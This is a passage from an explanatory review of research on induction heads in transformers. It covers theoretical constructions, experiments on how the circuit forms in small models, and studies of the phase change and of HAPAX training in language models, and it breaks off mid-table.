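A transformer can follow k hops with a depth that grows only with log k, because each further layer can double the number of hops. Once each position has stored where one hop leads, the next layer can look up what the destination has stored, which gives two hops, and another layer gives four. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also proved that a much shallower transformer of reasonable size cannot do this, assuming the conjecture that parallel computers cannot quickly tell one long cycle from two cycles half as long.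 *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) contrasts this with recurrent networks, which read text step by step and pass along a fixed-size memory. These networks need either a depth that grows in proportion to k or a memory of at least order n/k⁶.

### Matching more than one token

In real text, the next token usually depends on more than the current one. Theorists model this with order-k Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the last k tokens and nothing earlier. They draw new probabilities at random for every sequence, so a model cannot memorise them in training and has to estimate them from the text in front of it. A natural estimate is the conditional k-gram:

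P(s) = (times the last k tokens occurred earlier, followed by s) / (times they occurred earlier, followed by anything)

For k = 1, an induction head that splits its attention equally among all matches computes exactly this. If B followed A three times and C followed A once, B gets a probability of 0.75.

For larger k, earlier constructions used either k heads in the first layer or a third layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any k. The construction works as follows:

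1. **The first head summarises the preceding tokens.** At each position, it attends to the k previous positions with weights in the ratio 3 : 9 : 27 and so on, giving the oldest the most. For k = 2, the previous token gets a quarter of the attention and the one before it gets three quarters. Because the weights differ, the summary records the order of the tokens.
2. **The MLP shifts the summary forward by one token.** The model has to compare the k tokens before each earlier position with the last k tokens of the text, which include the current one. The oldest token in a summary outweighs all the others combined, so the MLP can pick it out with a threshold. It subtracts that token and adds the current one.
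3. **The second head looks for matches.** Each position's score is the cosine of the angle between its summary of the preceding tokens and the shifted summary at the end of the text. The cosine is 1 for an exact match and lower otherwise. If the model multiplies the scores by a large enough number, almost all of the attention goes to exact matches, and copying their tokens gives the conditional k-gram.

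Suppose the text ends in A B. A position just after an earlier A B has a cosine of 1, and one just after B A has 0.6. But a position just after A A has 0.95, because the most recent token counts least in the summary. The scale must be large enough to separate 0.95 from 1, and the gap narrows as k grows. For a sequence of length T, log T + k bits per parameter are enough, up to a constant factor.

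This construction needs few layers and heads but a large embedding dimension, 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens. With the 65,536-token vocabulary of Olsson and colleagues' models, each position would need 393,219 numbers instead of 768. A real model would have to compress its summaries, and the theorem does not cover that.

### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

Exact counting makes poor predictions from short texts. If the last two tokens have occurred together only once before, followed by B, exact counting gives B a probability of 1 and everything else 0. One surprise then produces an infinite loss. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, asked what the circuit computes when its attention is less sharp. Their construction has k heads in the first layer, each copying the token from a fixed distance back, and one head in the second. If every matching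 token counts equally, its prediction for token m is

P(m) = (e^κ/V + Σ_s e^(β·o(s)) · [x_s = m]) / (e^κ + Σ_s e^(β·o(s)))

Here s runs over earlier positions, and [x_s = m] is 1 if position s holds m and 0 otherwise. The overlap o(s) counts how many of the k tokens just before s match the token in the same place among the last k tokens of the text. β sets how much each match adds to the attention score. V is the vocabulary size, and the terms with κ appear only if the text begins with a special start token.

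In an example with k = 2, β = 2 and no start token, there are eight earlier positions. One follows an exact match and holds B, and three follow partial matches and hold C. The other four follow no match, and two of them hold B and two hold C.

| Overlap | Positions | Weight of each | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | e⁴ = 54.6 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | e² = 7.4 | 0 | 22.2 |
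| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B gets 56.6/80.8, or about 0.70, whereas exact counting would give 1. With β = 5, an exact match weighs e⁵, or about 148, times as much as a partial one, and B gets about 0.98. With β = 0, the overlap makes no difference and B gets 3/8, its share of the eight positions.

So the weight of a position shrinks exponentially with each token that fails to match. If there is no exact match, partial matches get the weight instead, without any separate rule. Older language models based on tables of word counts used similar methods, called smoothing and back-off. Unlike those models, the transformer uses a mixture that depends on the contents of the particular text, and it can use matches with gaps.

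A start token gives the model another way to hedge. Any attention that goes to it adds the same amount, e^κ/V, to every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had seen each one a little more often than it had. With very sharp attention and a suitable κ, the prediction becomes

P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

where N(m) counts the exact matches followed by m, N counts all exact matches, and α is the pseudo-count. With five tokens, α = 1 and one exact match followed by B, B gets 2/6 and the other four tokens get 1/6 each.

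Which method is better depends on the data. If the probabilities after "A B" are unrelated to those after "C B", partial matches carry no information and pseudo-counts are optimal. If contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, partial matches help.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both cases with k = 2 and five tokens. They compared their construction with a trained model of the same simplified design and with a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalisation. In the first case, the trained models came close to the optimal predictions with or without a start token. As the formula predicts, they spread attention over partial matches when there was no start token, and relied on exact matches and the start token when there was one. In the second case, all three models performed about equally well and beat every fixed pseudo-count. The construction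 had only two trainable numbers in this case, one β for each matching position.

The attention patterns also agreed. In the standard transformer, one first-layer head copied the previous token, another copied the one before it, and the second-layer head attended to both full and partial matches. In the second case, the simplified models gave more weight to a match on the most recent token, which fits the way the researchers generated the data. They show the agreement mostly through curves and attention maps, so it is hard to quantify. In one comparison, which had no start token, they also began training with first-layer heads that already copied the right positions, so that run gives little evidence about whether training would find those heads by itself.

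These results make the looser induction rule from 2022 somewhat more plausible, since the ordinary circuit already uses inexact matches. But each token in these experiments either matches or doesn't. Matching an English word with its French translation would also require the model to represent the two words similarly.

### Whether training finds these solutions

A lower bound applies regardless of how a model is trained, but a construction only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may produce different weights or none that work. For example, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three induction circuits that compete during training in three-layer models trained on first-order Markov data. Any of the three can solve the task.

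Some theorists have proved results about training itself, but only for simplified models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns induction on first-order chains. The proof trains only the position weights and one attention scale, in separate stages, and assumes that the MLP already works. There is no such proof for third-order chains, although a trained two-layer model developed attention patterns close to those in the construction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, also for a modified transformer and a minimal task. Experiments on Markov data, covered in the next section, have also shown that learning goes through stages.

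Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven general theories of what transformers can do. They worked out which tasks each theory predicts to be easy or hard, then compared the predictions with experiments. The tasks included induction with one, two and three hops over an alphabet of four letters. In the first experiment, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch and tested them on new sequences of the same length. They counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one of five training runs reached 90 percent accuracy, after adjusting for chance. In the second, they trained on sequences of up to 32 letters and tested on sequences of up to 256. In the third, they gave five pretrained language models a description of the task and three solved examples.

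| Hops | Trained from scratch, same length | Trained on up to 32 letters, tested on 256 | Pretrained models, 128 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved up to 256 letters | solved | not solved |
| 2 | solved only at 8 letters | not solved | not solved |
| 3 | never solved | not solved | not solved |

Six of the theories address k-hop induction. Five of them predict that it is easy for any fixed number of hops, but this held only for one hop, and even then only 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding worked on the longer sequences. The sixth theory, C-RASP, describes transformers whose attention can only average evenly over earlier positions, so it predicts that even one hop is hard. That prediction was wrong, but across all the tasks C-RASP matched 16 of 19 outcomes in the first experiment, more than any other theory. Its predictions for two and three hops may have been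 right for the wrong reason, since the one-hop models can attend according to content.

Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty were generally much more reliable than predictions of ease. They attributed many of the failures to problems with learning. In one lookup task, a model had to determine whether a given edge appeared in a list, and it failed when it received feedback only on the final answer. Small transformers learned the task at almost every length when the researchers placed the question before the list and gave feedback on every edge. The two-hop failure may have a similar cause. Each model trained for only 2,048 steps, while *Invariant Learning Dynamics* trained its two-hop model for 50,000 steps and included the easier one-hop answers in training.

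The pretrained models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. Their failure at one hop does not mean they lack induction heads. With four letters and 128 positions, each letter appears about 32 times, so a head that matches on one token would spread its attention over all the earlier occurrences instead of picking the latest. The models also had to answer in a set format after the sequence ended, so the last letter was no longer the current token when they answered. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at this length, including all three versions of induction.

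## Training small models on artificial data to see how the circuit forms

The proofs don't show whether ordinary training finds an induction circuit or in what order its parts appear. Researchers can study this by training small models on data they generate themselves. They know the right answer for every sequence, and they can repeat a training run with one thing changed. The runs also take little compute. A standard run in Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

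### A task that requires the context

Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence consists of two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image that shows one of the two characters again. The model has to give the query's label. If A and B are the two characters, the right answer after "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The researchers reassigned the labels for every sequence, so a model could not succeed by memorising each character's label.

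Most of the experiments used 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. The models were attention-only, with two layers of eight heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

Early in training, accuracy rose to about 50 percent and stayed there. The model had learned to choose from the two labels in the sequence instead of all five, but it gave both the same probability. The loss then dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend from the query to the correct label. The model also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it had learned a general rule.

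### Clamping parts of the circuit

To find out what caused the plateau and the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, fixing chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training and letting the model learn the rest. Clamping shows how learning one part of a circuit affects the learning of the others, whereas ablation and activation patching usually show what a finished model relies on.

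One study divided the induction circuit into five steps: attending to the previous token, copying its content forward, reading queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream, matching the query to a key, and copying the label to the output.

For these runs they used a single second-layer head, which is enough to produce the plateau and the drop.

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
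|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| all of the first layer's work | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| the correct attention pattern in the second layer | copying | smoothly, with no plateau |
| perfect copying | the first layer's work and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
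| the first layer's work and perfect copying | matching | almost smoothly |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's work, matching, and copying. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The researchers used clamps to isolate matching and copying, but never the first layer's work, so the claim that it also develops smoothly is an inference.

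Clamping has to act on activations because fixing the weights gives misleading results. When the researchers used a trained first layer from a run with a different random initialization, the second layer learned much more slowly than it did with a first layer trained from its own initialization. Each run stores the previous token's content in different directions of the residual stream, and a new second layer has to find them. Clamping activations can also affect the results, since the clamp that replaces the first layer keeps the current and previous tokens separate, which makes the second layer's task slightly easier.

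A more common method takes snapshots of an ordinary training run and calculates how well each would perform if one part of the circuit were perfect. Singh and colleagues also tried this and found a sudden improvement even in copying, because copying develops alongside the other parts in an ordinary run and depends on them. Only clamping showed that copying improves smoothly when everything else is in place.

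### Why gradual learning produces a sudden drop

The researchers illustrate the interaction with a small mathematical model in which three vectors have to reach the right values together. With single numbers in place of the vectors and a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). While b and c are small, changing a hardly affects the loss, so a grows slowly. Likewise, b and c each grow slowly while the other two are small.

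If all three numbers start at 0.1 and we treat training as continuous, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They then take only 1.4 units to reach 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.04. If b and c are already 1, a grows at the rate 1 − a and goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, and the loss falls by the same proportion in each unit of time. The plateau therefore doesn't require any abrupt event inside the model. It also gets longer with more interacting parts, since each part grows slowly while the others are small.

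Singh and colleagues used the three parts to explain the timing of the drop. It came later with more characters, which slowed only the learning of matching, and with more labels, which slowed only the learning of copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train a language model to test this.

### Redundant heads and what ablation can miss

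All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest one, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that none of the heads matters much.

They then tested second-layer heads one at a time by switching off all the others. The strongest head reached 98 percent accuracy and another reached 75 percent, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two labels. The heads' contributions add together, so the weaker heads can jointly make up for the loss of the strongest.

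The same thing happened in the first layer, which had three previous-token heads. Removing them one at a time made only one look important. Keeping only one at a time showed that each could supply at least one induction head well enough for that induction head to beat guessing. A component may therefore have a function even if removing it has little effect, because another component may perform the same function. Testing each component alone, as well as removing it, helps reveal this overlap.

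The model could learn the task without the spare heads, but it took longer. When the researchers left only one second-layer head active from the start of training, the model still reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, whichever head they chose. Extra heads seem to speed up training by making a good starting point more likely.

The other five first-layer heads helped with copying. When the researchers removed these heads' outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34 percent. The simplest induction circuit copies straight from the embeddings, so even a model trained only on this task learned a more complicated version. The main clamping results held across five random starting points.

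### Simpler strategies along the way

Models trained on Markov chains also pause at a partial solution. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only models on chains of two or three tokens, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. The models went through three strategies, which we can compare on the sequence A B A B A B A:

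| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | two possible tokens | 0.50 |
| Single-token frequencies | B is 3 of the 7 tokens | 0.43 |
| Bigram induction | B followed A 3 times out of 3, plus one pseudo-count per token | 0.80 |

The researchers measured how far the model's predictions were from each strategy's at every stage of training. The loss first dropped quickly to the level expected from predicting with single-token frequencies, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again as the predictions shifted to bigram induction. By the end, the attention patterns in both layers matched those of an induction circuit. In one-layer models, the loss never dropped a second time.

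To test whether the intermediate strategy helps the model reach the final one, the researchers changed the training data so that single-token frequencies carried no information. Models trained on this data learned bigram induction much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The simpler strategy therefore seems to have delayed the better one. Changing the data may also have affected learning in other ways, and the researchers present the result as evidence rather than proof.

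Models also learned in stages when the next token depended on the previous two. Those with three heads per layer began by guessing uniformly, then used single tokens, then pairs, and finally triples. Those with one head per layer got no further than pairs. The previous section's construction with one head per layer can handle triples, but it relies on an MLP, which these models lacked.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used an item-label task like the one with handwritten characters and also found an early stage in which the network guesses among the labels in the context. The query then attends more to labels than to items. To test whether this attention leads to the induction head, Reddy built a simplified circuit with three adjustable attention parameters and set the one that controls attention to labels to zero. The sudden improvement still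 occurred, so the induction head can form without this early attention to labels.

### The last step develops first

An induction circuit works from the first layer to the output, but training may build it in the opposite order. Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads N item-label pairs and has to give the label of one item. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each item's vector. Starting from zero, and with data that favours no direction, the researchers proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways. Just three of the 19 quantities grew large in their experiments:

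- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β sets how strongly the query attends to labels whose stored item matches it.
- γ sets how strongly the model outputs what the second layer retrieved.

α, β and γ correspond closely to the first-layer, matching and copying parts that Singh and colleagues identified by clamping. When only these three were allowed to change, training followed almost the same course, and induction emerged slightly sooner.

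Muşat and colleagues prove that γ passes one half first, then β, then α. Before training, attention spreads evenly over the context, so the second layer retrieves an average of the whole context. The correct label is only one of the 2N + 1 vectors in that average, so the training signal for outputting what the model retrieves is weak, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the context grows. γ therefore emerges in a time proportional to N.

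Once γ is in place, better matching can reduce the loss. The untrained first layer already copies a little of each item into its label's position, but this signal also shrinks as 1/N. The combined effect on β is proportional to 1/N², so β takes time proportional to N² to grow. Once it has grown, attending to the previous item reduces the loss substantially, and α rises quickly. With twice as many pairs in the context, the whole process takes about four times as long.

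The proof of this order assumes that only the three quantities can change, that the input vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the query always refers to the last pair. Edelman and colleagues also found that the second layer moves towards the right solution first in a simplified model of their Markov task. They saw signs of the same order in real transformers, but less clearly.

Their simplified model also predicted that the first layer, while learning to attend one token back, would temporarily favour other odd-numbered distances, such as three tokens back, which do not help with the task. The transformers they trained showed this pattern shortly before the induction head formed, which suggests that the simplified model captures something about how real transformers learn.

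### Which data favours induction over memorisation

In the experiments described so far, a model could do well only by using the context. Ordinary text also rewards memorisation, since many words have stable meanings and common continuations. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on data that allowed both strategies. Each model saw eight images of characters with their labels, followed by a query. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label instead of using the context.

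They then tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen, gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, and measured accuracy on the query. For memorisation, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and left the query's character out of the context.

Four properties of the training data raised in-context accuracy:

- **Burstiness:** the query's character appeared three times in the context in a larger share of sequences.
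- **Many rare classes:** accuracy improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.
- **Changing labels:** a character could have several labels, but kept the same one within a sequence.
- **Variation within classes:** the model saw different people's drawings of the same character.

The first, second and fourth also reduced memorisation. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough on its own. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance at in-context learning on such data.

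Models usually acquired one ability at the expense of the other. The exception came when the researchers made some characters much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution:

p(class of rank r) ∝ 1/r^s

With s = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common. At this value the models memorised the ten most common characters but not the rare ones, and they still learned new characters from the context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with s close to 1. The best value of s may depend on how researchers train the model.

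Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for induction heads. Reddy reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and an MLP that predicts the label, and found that in-context learning emerged together with an induction head. Reddy explains the trade-off between memorisation and in-context learning by which strategy the network learns first. Once either one brings the loss close to zero, little loss remains to drive learning of the other. Having more classes, or more variation within them, slows memorisation, while burstiness provides more examples for learning induction. Under a Zipf distribution, the network can memorise the common classes while induction still reduces the loss on the many rare ones.

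Burstiness has a counterpart in text, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates into how often a token recurs within the context and how reliably the same token follows it each time. In a *Harry Potter* book, "The Dursleys" is high on both. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness may also help by bringing matching items closer together, as a shorter context would, but they have not tested this.

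### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some models became worse at in-context learning later in training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same decline in models of several sizes. The models first learned in context, then came to rely on knowledge stored in their weights instead, while the training loss kept falling.

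Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer attention-only model and looked at what replaced induction. They used 12,800 characters with fixed labels and always included the query's character in the context. They then tested the model on sequences with swapped labels. For example, if the model had learned in training that X has label 24 and Y has label 25, they would present X 25 Y 24 X. Early in training the model answered 25, the label that induction would copy from the sequence, but later it answered 24.

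In this later strategy, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning, the model uses its weights to recognise which label in the context belongs to the query, then copies that label. This is not simple memorisation, because the model did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads. The change happens in the first layer, where heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead. The researchers checked this by combining weights from different points in one training run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier snapshots, the model behaved much as it had at those points, except in the earliest snapshots. When they froze the first layer at a given point, the model kept the strategy it had then.

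So a head that once took part in induction can remain almost unchanged while the circuit around it does something else. Identifying a head's role at one point in training does not guarantee that it will have the same role later.

The two strategies also help each other. On data that only induction could solve, the model learned very slowly from scratch. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of the earlier run, when the model no longer relied on induction. That layer might have helped only because it had once been used for induction, so they trained another model on data that only the later strategy could solve. Its second layer also made induction easy to learn, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that, it was probably too specialised. Once the later strategy had fully formed, switching to data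 that allowed both strategies did not bring induction back.

Induction therefore appears first because it is quick to learn and shares parts with the slower strategy, and it fades because the slower strategy eventually does better on this data. Singh and colleagues suspected that induction was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the slower strategy matched a drawing to a fixed label. When they made the matching image in the context identical to the query, induction persisted. It also showed no sign of declining during the run in a 12-layer model with MLPs.

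Induction may therefore be less likely to fade in language models, because two occurrences of a token start with the same embedding. The looser matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed, between related but different words, is closer to the case in which induction faded.

### What may not carry over to language models

The clamping experiments used five labels, and Edelman and colleagues' chains had two or three tokens, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that vocabulary size affects which part of the circuit takes longest to learn, so the parts may develop at different relative speeds in a language model. Singh and colleagues also trained their models to predict only the final answer in each sequence, while a language model learns to predict every token.

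A model trained on a small, fixed vocabulary can also take a shortcut, as Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) point out in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*. It could memorise the tokens that need matching and carry out induction only for those. Their benchmark prevents this by using fresh random vectors instead of tokens. The query resembles one earlier vector, and the model has to base its prediction on the vector that followed that earlier one. Transformers with 2 to 32 layers still developed previous-token and induction heads as the loss dropped, so the basic circuit does not depend on a small vocabulary or on having only two layers. When the researchers froze one such model's attention layers and retrained only its input and output layers, the model quickly learned an Omniglot task.

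But on this benchmark too, little besides matching and copying lowers the loss, while a model trained on text can lower its loss in many other ways. The amount of training data also differs. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of new sequences, so memorising particular ones would help little.

The number of stages can also depend on the task. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a model trained on a copying task like Reddy's formed its induction head in a single stage. When the model instead had to infer from the examples which of several tasks to perform, its circuits emerged in several stages.

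## Watching and altering the training of language models

Researchers have also tracked models as they train on ordinary text to see when induction heads form and what else changes at that time. In other experiments, they have altered the training to test whether those changes depend on the heads.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with at least two layers, several things changed during one short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which the researchers called the phase change. The large models reached it only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

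During this stretch, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. It was about the same at every model size. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared at the same time. The loss curve also had a bump. A model's loss normally falls more and more slowly, and this was the only point where the fall sped up again. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill like arithmetic would barely show on it. A visible bump means the model's predictions changed very widely.

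The researchers also compared the models' predictions directly. For each snapshot of a model, they recorded the log-probability it gave the correct token at 10,000 places, each in a different text. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists of numbers varied most, and plotted each model's path along the first two directions. The paths turned during the phase change.

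One-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed small. Earlier work had found that one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws from deeper ones, meaning that their loss improves differently with size. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the lack of induction heads may be the reason.

The jump does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, predictions largely stopped improving around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they kept improving well past it. Models of different sizes also improved by similar amounts when the researchers measured from various positions to the last token of an 8,192-token context.

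We would expect all this if induction heads caused the improvement, but something else could have caused both. The researchers found no scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings that would explain the timing. They also retrained the small models on books alone and saw the same changes. However, they trained each model only once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

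The evidence on timing is also coarser for the larger models. The researchers saved those models each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot came at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so each of these models has at most one snapshot inside the window. The two changes could therefore have looked simultaneous even if the heads had formed somewhat before or after the loss improved.

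### What sets the timing

The number of tokens a model needs before the phase change depends on how researchers train it. *In Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the researchers trained models with different batch sizes (the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights) and context lengths. They recorded when the prefix-matching score began to rise and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens:

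N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size, C is the context length in tokens, and T is a constant of about 570,000. With 1,024-token contexts, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 410 million for a batch of 512. Its predictions correlated closely with the observed values (r = 0.986) in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect.

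This supports the finding that small and large models form induction heads at the same point in training, but it also makes that timing less surprising. Olsson and colleagues' models all had the same context length and, up to that point, about the same number of tokens per update. They should therefore have reached the phase change together under this formula, whatever their size.

The formula does not fit those models well. They processed about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens instead of 2.5 billion. Their contexts were longer than any the researchers tested, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads' formation. The constant T probably depends on such choices.

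### How strong the evidence is for large models

Olsson and colleagues graded each of their arguments separately for three groups of models. These are their grades for the boldest claim, that induction heads provide most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and improvement appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
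| Changing the architecture moves both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads from trained models | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| Extrapolating from small models | – | – | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

They were more confident that induction heads provide some in-context learning. They rated the evidence for this as strong and causal in both groups of small models, and medium in large ones. The bolder claim about large models rests mainly on the shared timing. The researchers add that the timing is better evidence about the phase change than about the end of training, because a model could replace one mechanism with another while its token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats.

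The argument by extrapolation partly fills this gap. Small and large models go through the same phase change, gain about the same amount from context, form induction heads and follow similar paths in plots of their predictions. The researchers ask where the change would happen if large models used a different mechanism, and why none of the measurements show it.

The measurements may miss a change in mechanism between small and large models, because large models gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens of a text, which the token-loss difference leaves out. The paper's appendix also records two differences. Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly before the halfway point in the models with 24 and 40 layers. Heads in the large models also divide less sharply into those with high and low prefix-matching scores. Neither difference shows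 that the mechanism changes, but small and large models are less alike than the argument for a shared mechanism suggests.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that the extra combinations of heads that only large models have room for may also form during the phase change, and together provide more of the improvement than induction heads do. The shared timing would occur under either explanation, so it cannot distinguish between them.

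### Making induction possible in one layer

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues used the change to the keys mentioned earlier, which lets induction heads form within a single layer. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Training sets the number α separately for each head, and the function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. When this value is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token. In the sequence A B C A, the final A then matches the key at position 2, so the head can copy the B there without the help of a previous-token head.

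If induction heads are the main source of the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it earlier. If several mechanisms contribute, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models showed the jump in the token-loss difference, and the two-layer models showed it sooner than usual.

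This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is what one-layer models lack. But smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, so they may also help heads that use it for something other than induction. The researchers tried the change only in one- and two-layer models. In their view, it shows that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and larger models may have other mechanisms.

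### Controlling the circuit through the data

Other researchers have changed the training data rather than the architecture. In one of the experiments behind the timing formula, they varied how many stretches of training text contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they started to form. No induction heads formed when only 30 percent of the stretches contained repeated pairs. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either.

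Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked out which tokens to emphasise by measuring a trained model with 3 million parameters. They estimated how much each head's weights could vary without raising the loss, and how this would change if a particular token in a particular context counted slightly more in training. The results form a matrix χ, with a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. For small changes,

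change in the heads = χ · change in the weights on the data

They then split χ into pairs, each linking one pattern of tokens to one pattern of heads. The second-strongest pair linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. To strengthen or weaken that circuit, they therefore gave the linked tokens more or less weight in the training loss. More weight made the circuit form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

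These experiments show that repetition in the text drives the formation of induction heads, and that researchers can control this formation without changing the model's design. They do not show what a model loses when the heads fail to form.

### Taking away the reward for copying

Many researchers had read the phase change as the point at which a wide range of in-context abilities begins to develop. Şahin and colleagues tested this reading with a training method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, with the same settings and the same random seed. One model trained normally. For the other, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. This means leaving out position j if

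(x_(j−1), x_j) = (x_(i−1), x_i) for some earlier position i

The model still reads these tokens, but it gets no training signal for predicting them. If each word is one token in "The Dursleys had a son. The Dursleys had a secret.", HAPAX leaves out the loss on the second occurrences of "Dursleys", "had" and "a", because each completes a pair that appeared earlier. It keeps the loss on "secret" because "a secret" is new. Such repeats make up the 31.7 percent of training tokens mentioned at the start.

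HAPAX discourages induction as well as withholding the reward for it. Wherever the loss remains, the correct token differs from every token that followed the current token earlier in the text. In the example, copying "son" in place of "secret" would raise the loss. As training went on, the HAPAX model became worse at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text.

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and the model had to predict the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on extractive few-shot tasks. For example, its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed items was 19.1 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for the ordinary model.

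To check whether the drop in copying came simply from training on fewer tokens, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out of each text, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model. The drop therefore depended on which tokens they left out. They did not run this control for the full 19,900 training steps, so it cannot rule out later effects of having less training signal.

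### What survived without the phase change

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. The researchers ran each task with ordinary prompts and again with the right answer kept out of the examples.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | ordinary | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| 1 billion parameters | HAPAX | 19.5% | 22.1% |
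| 2.8 billion parameters | ordinary | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HAPAX | 25.2% | 30.3% |

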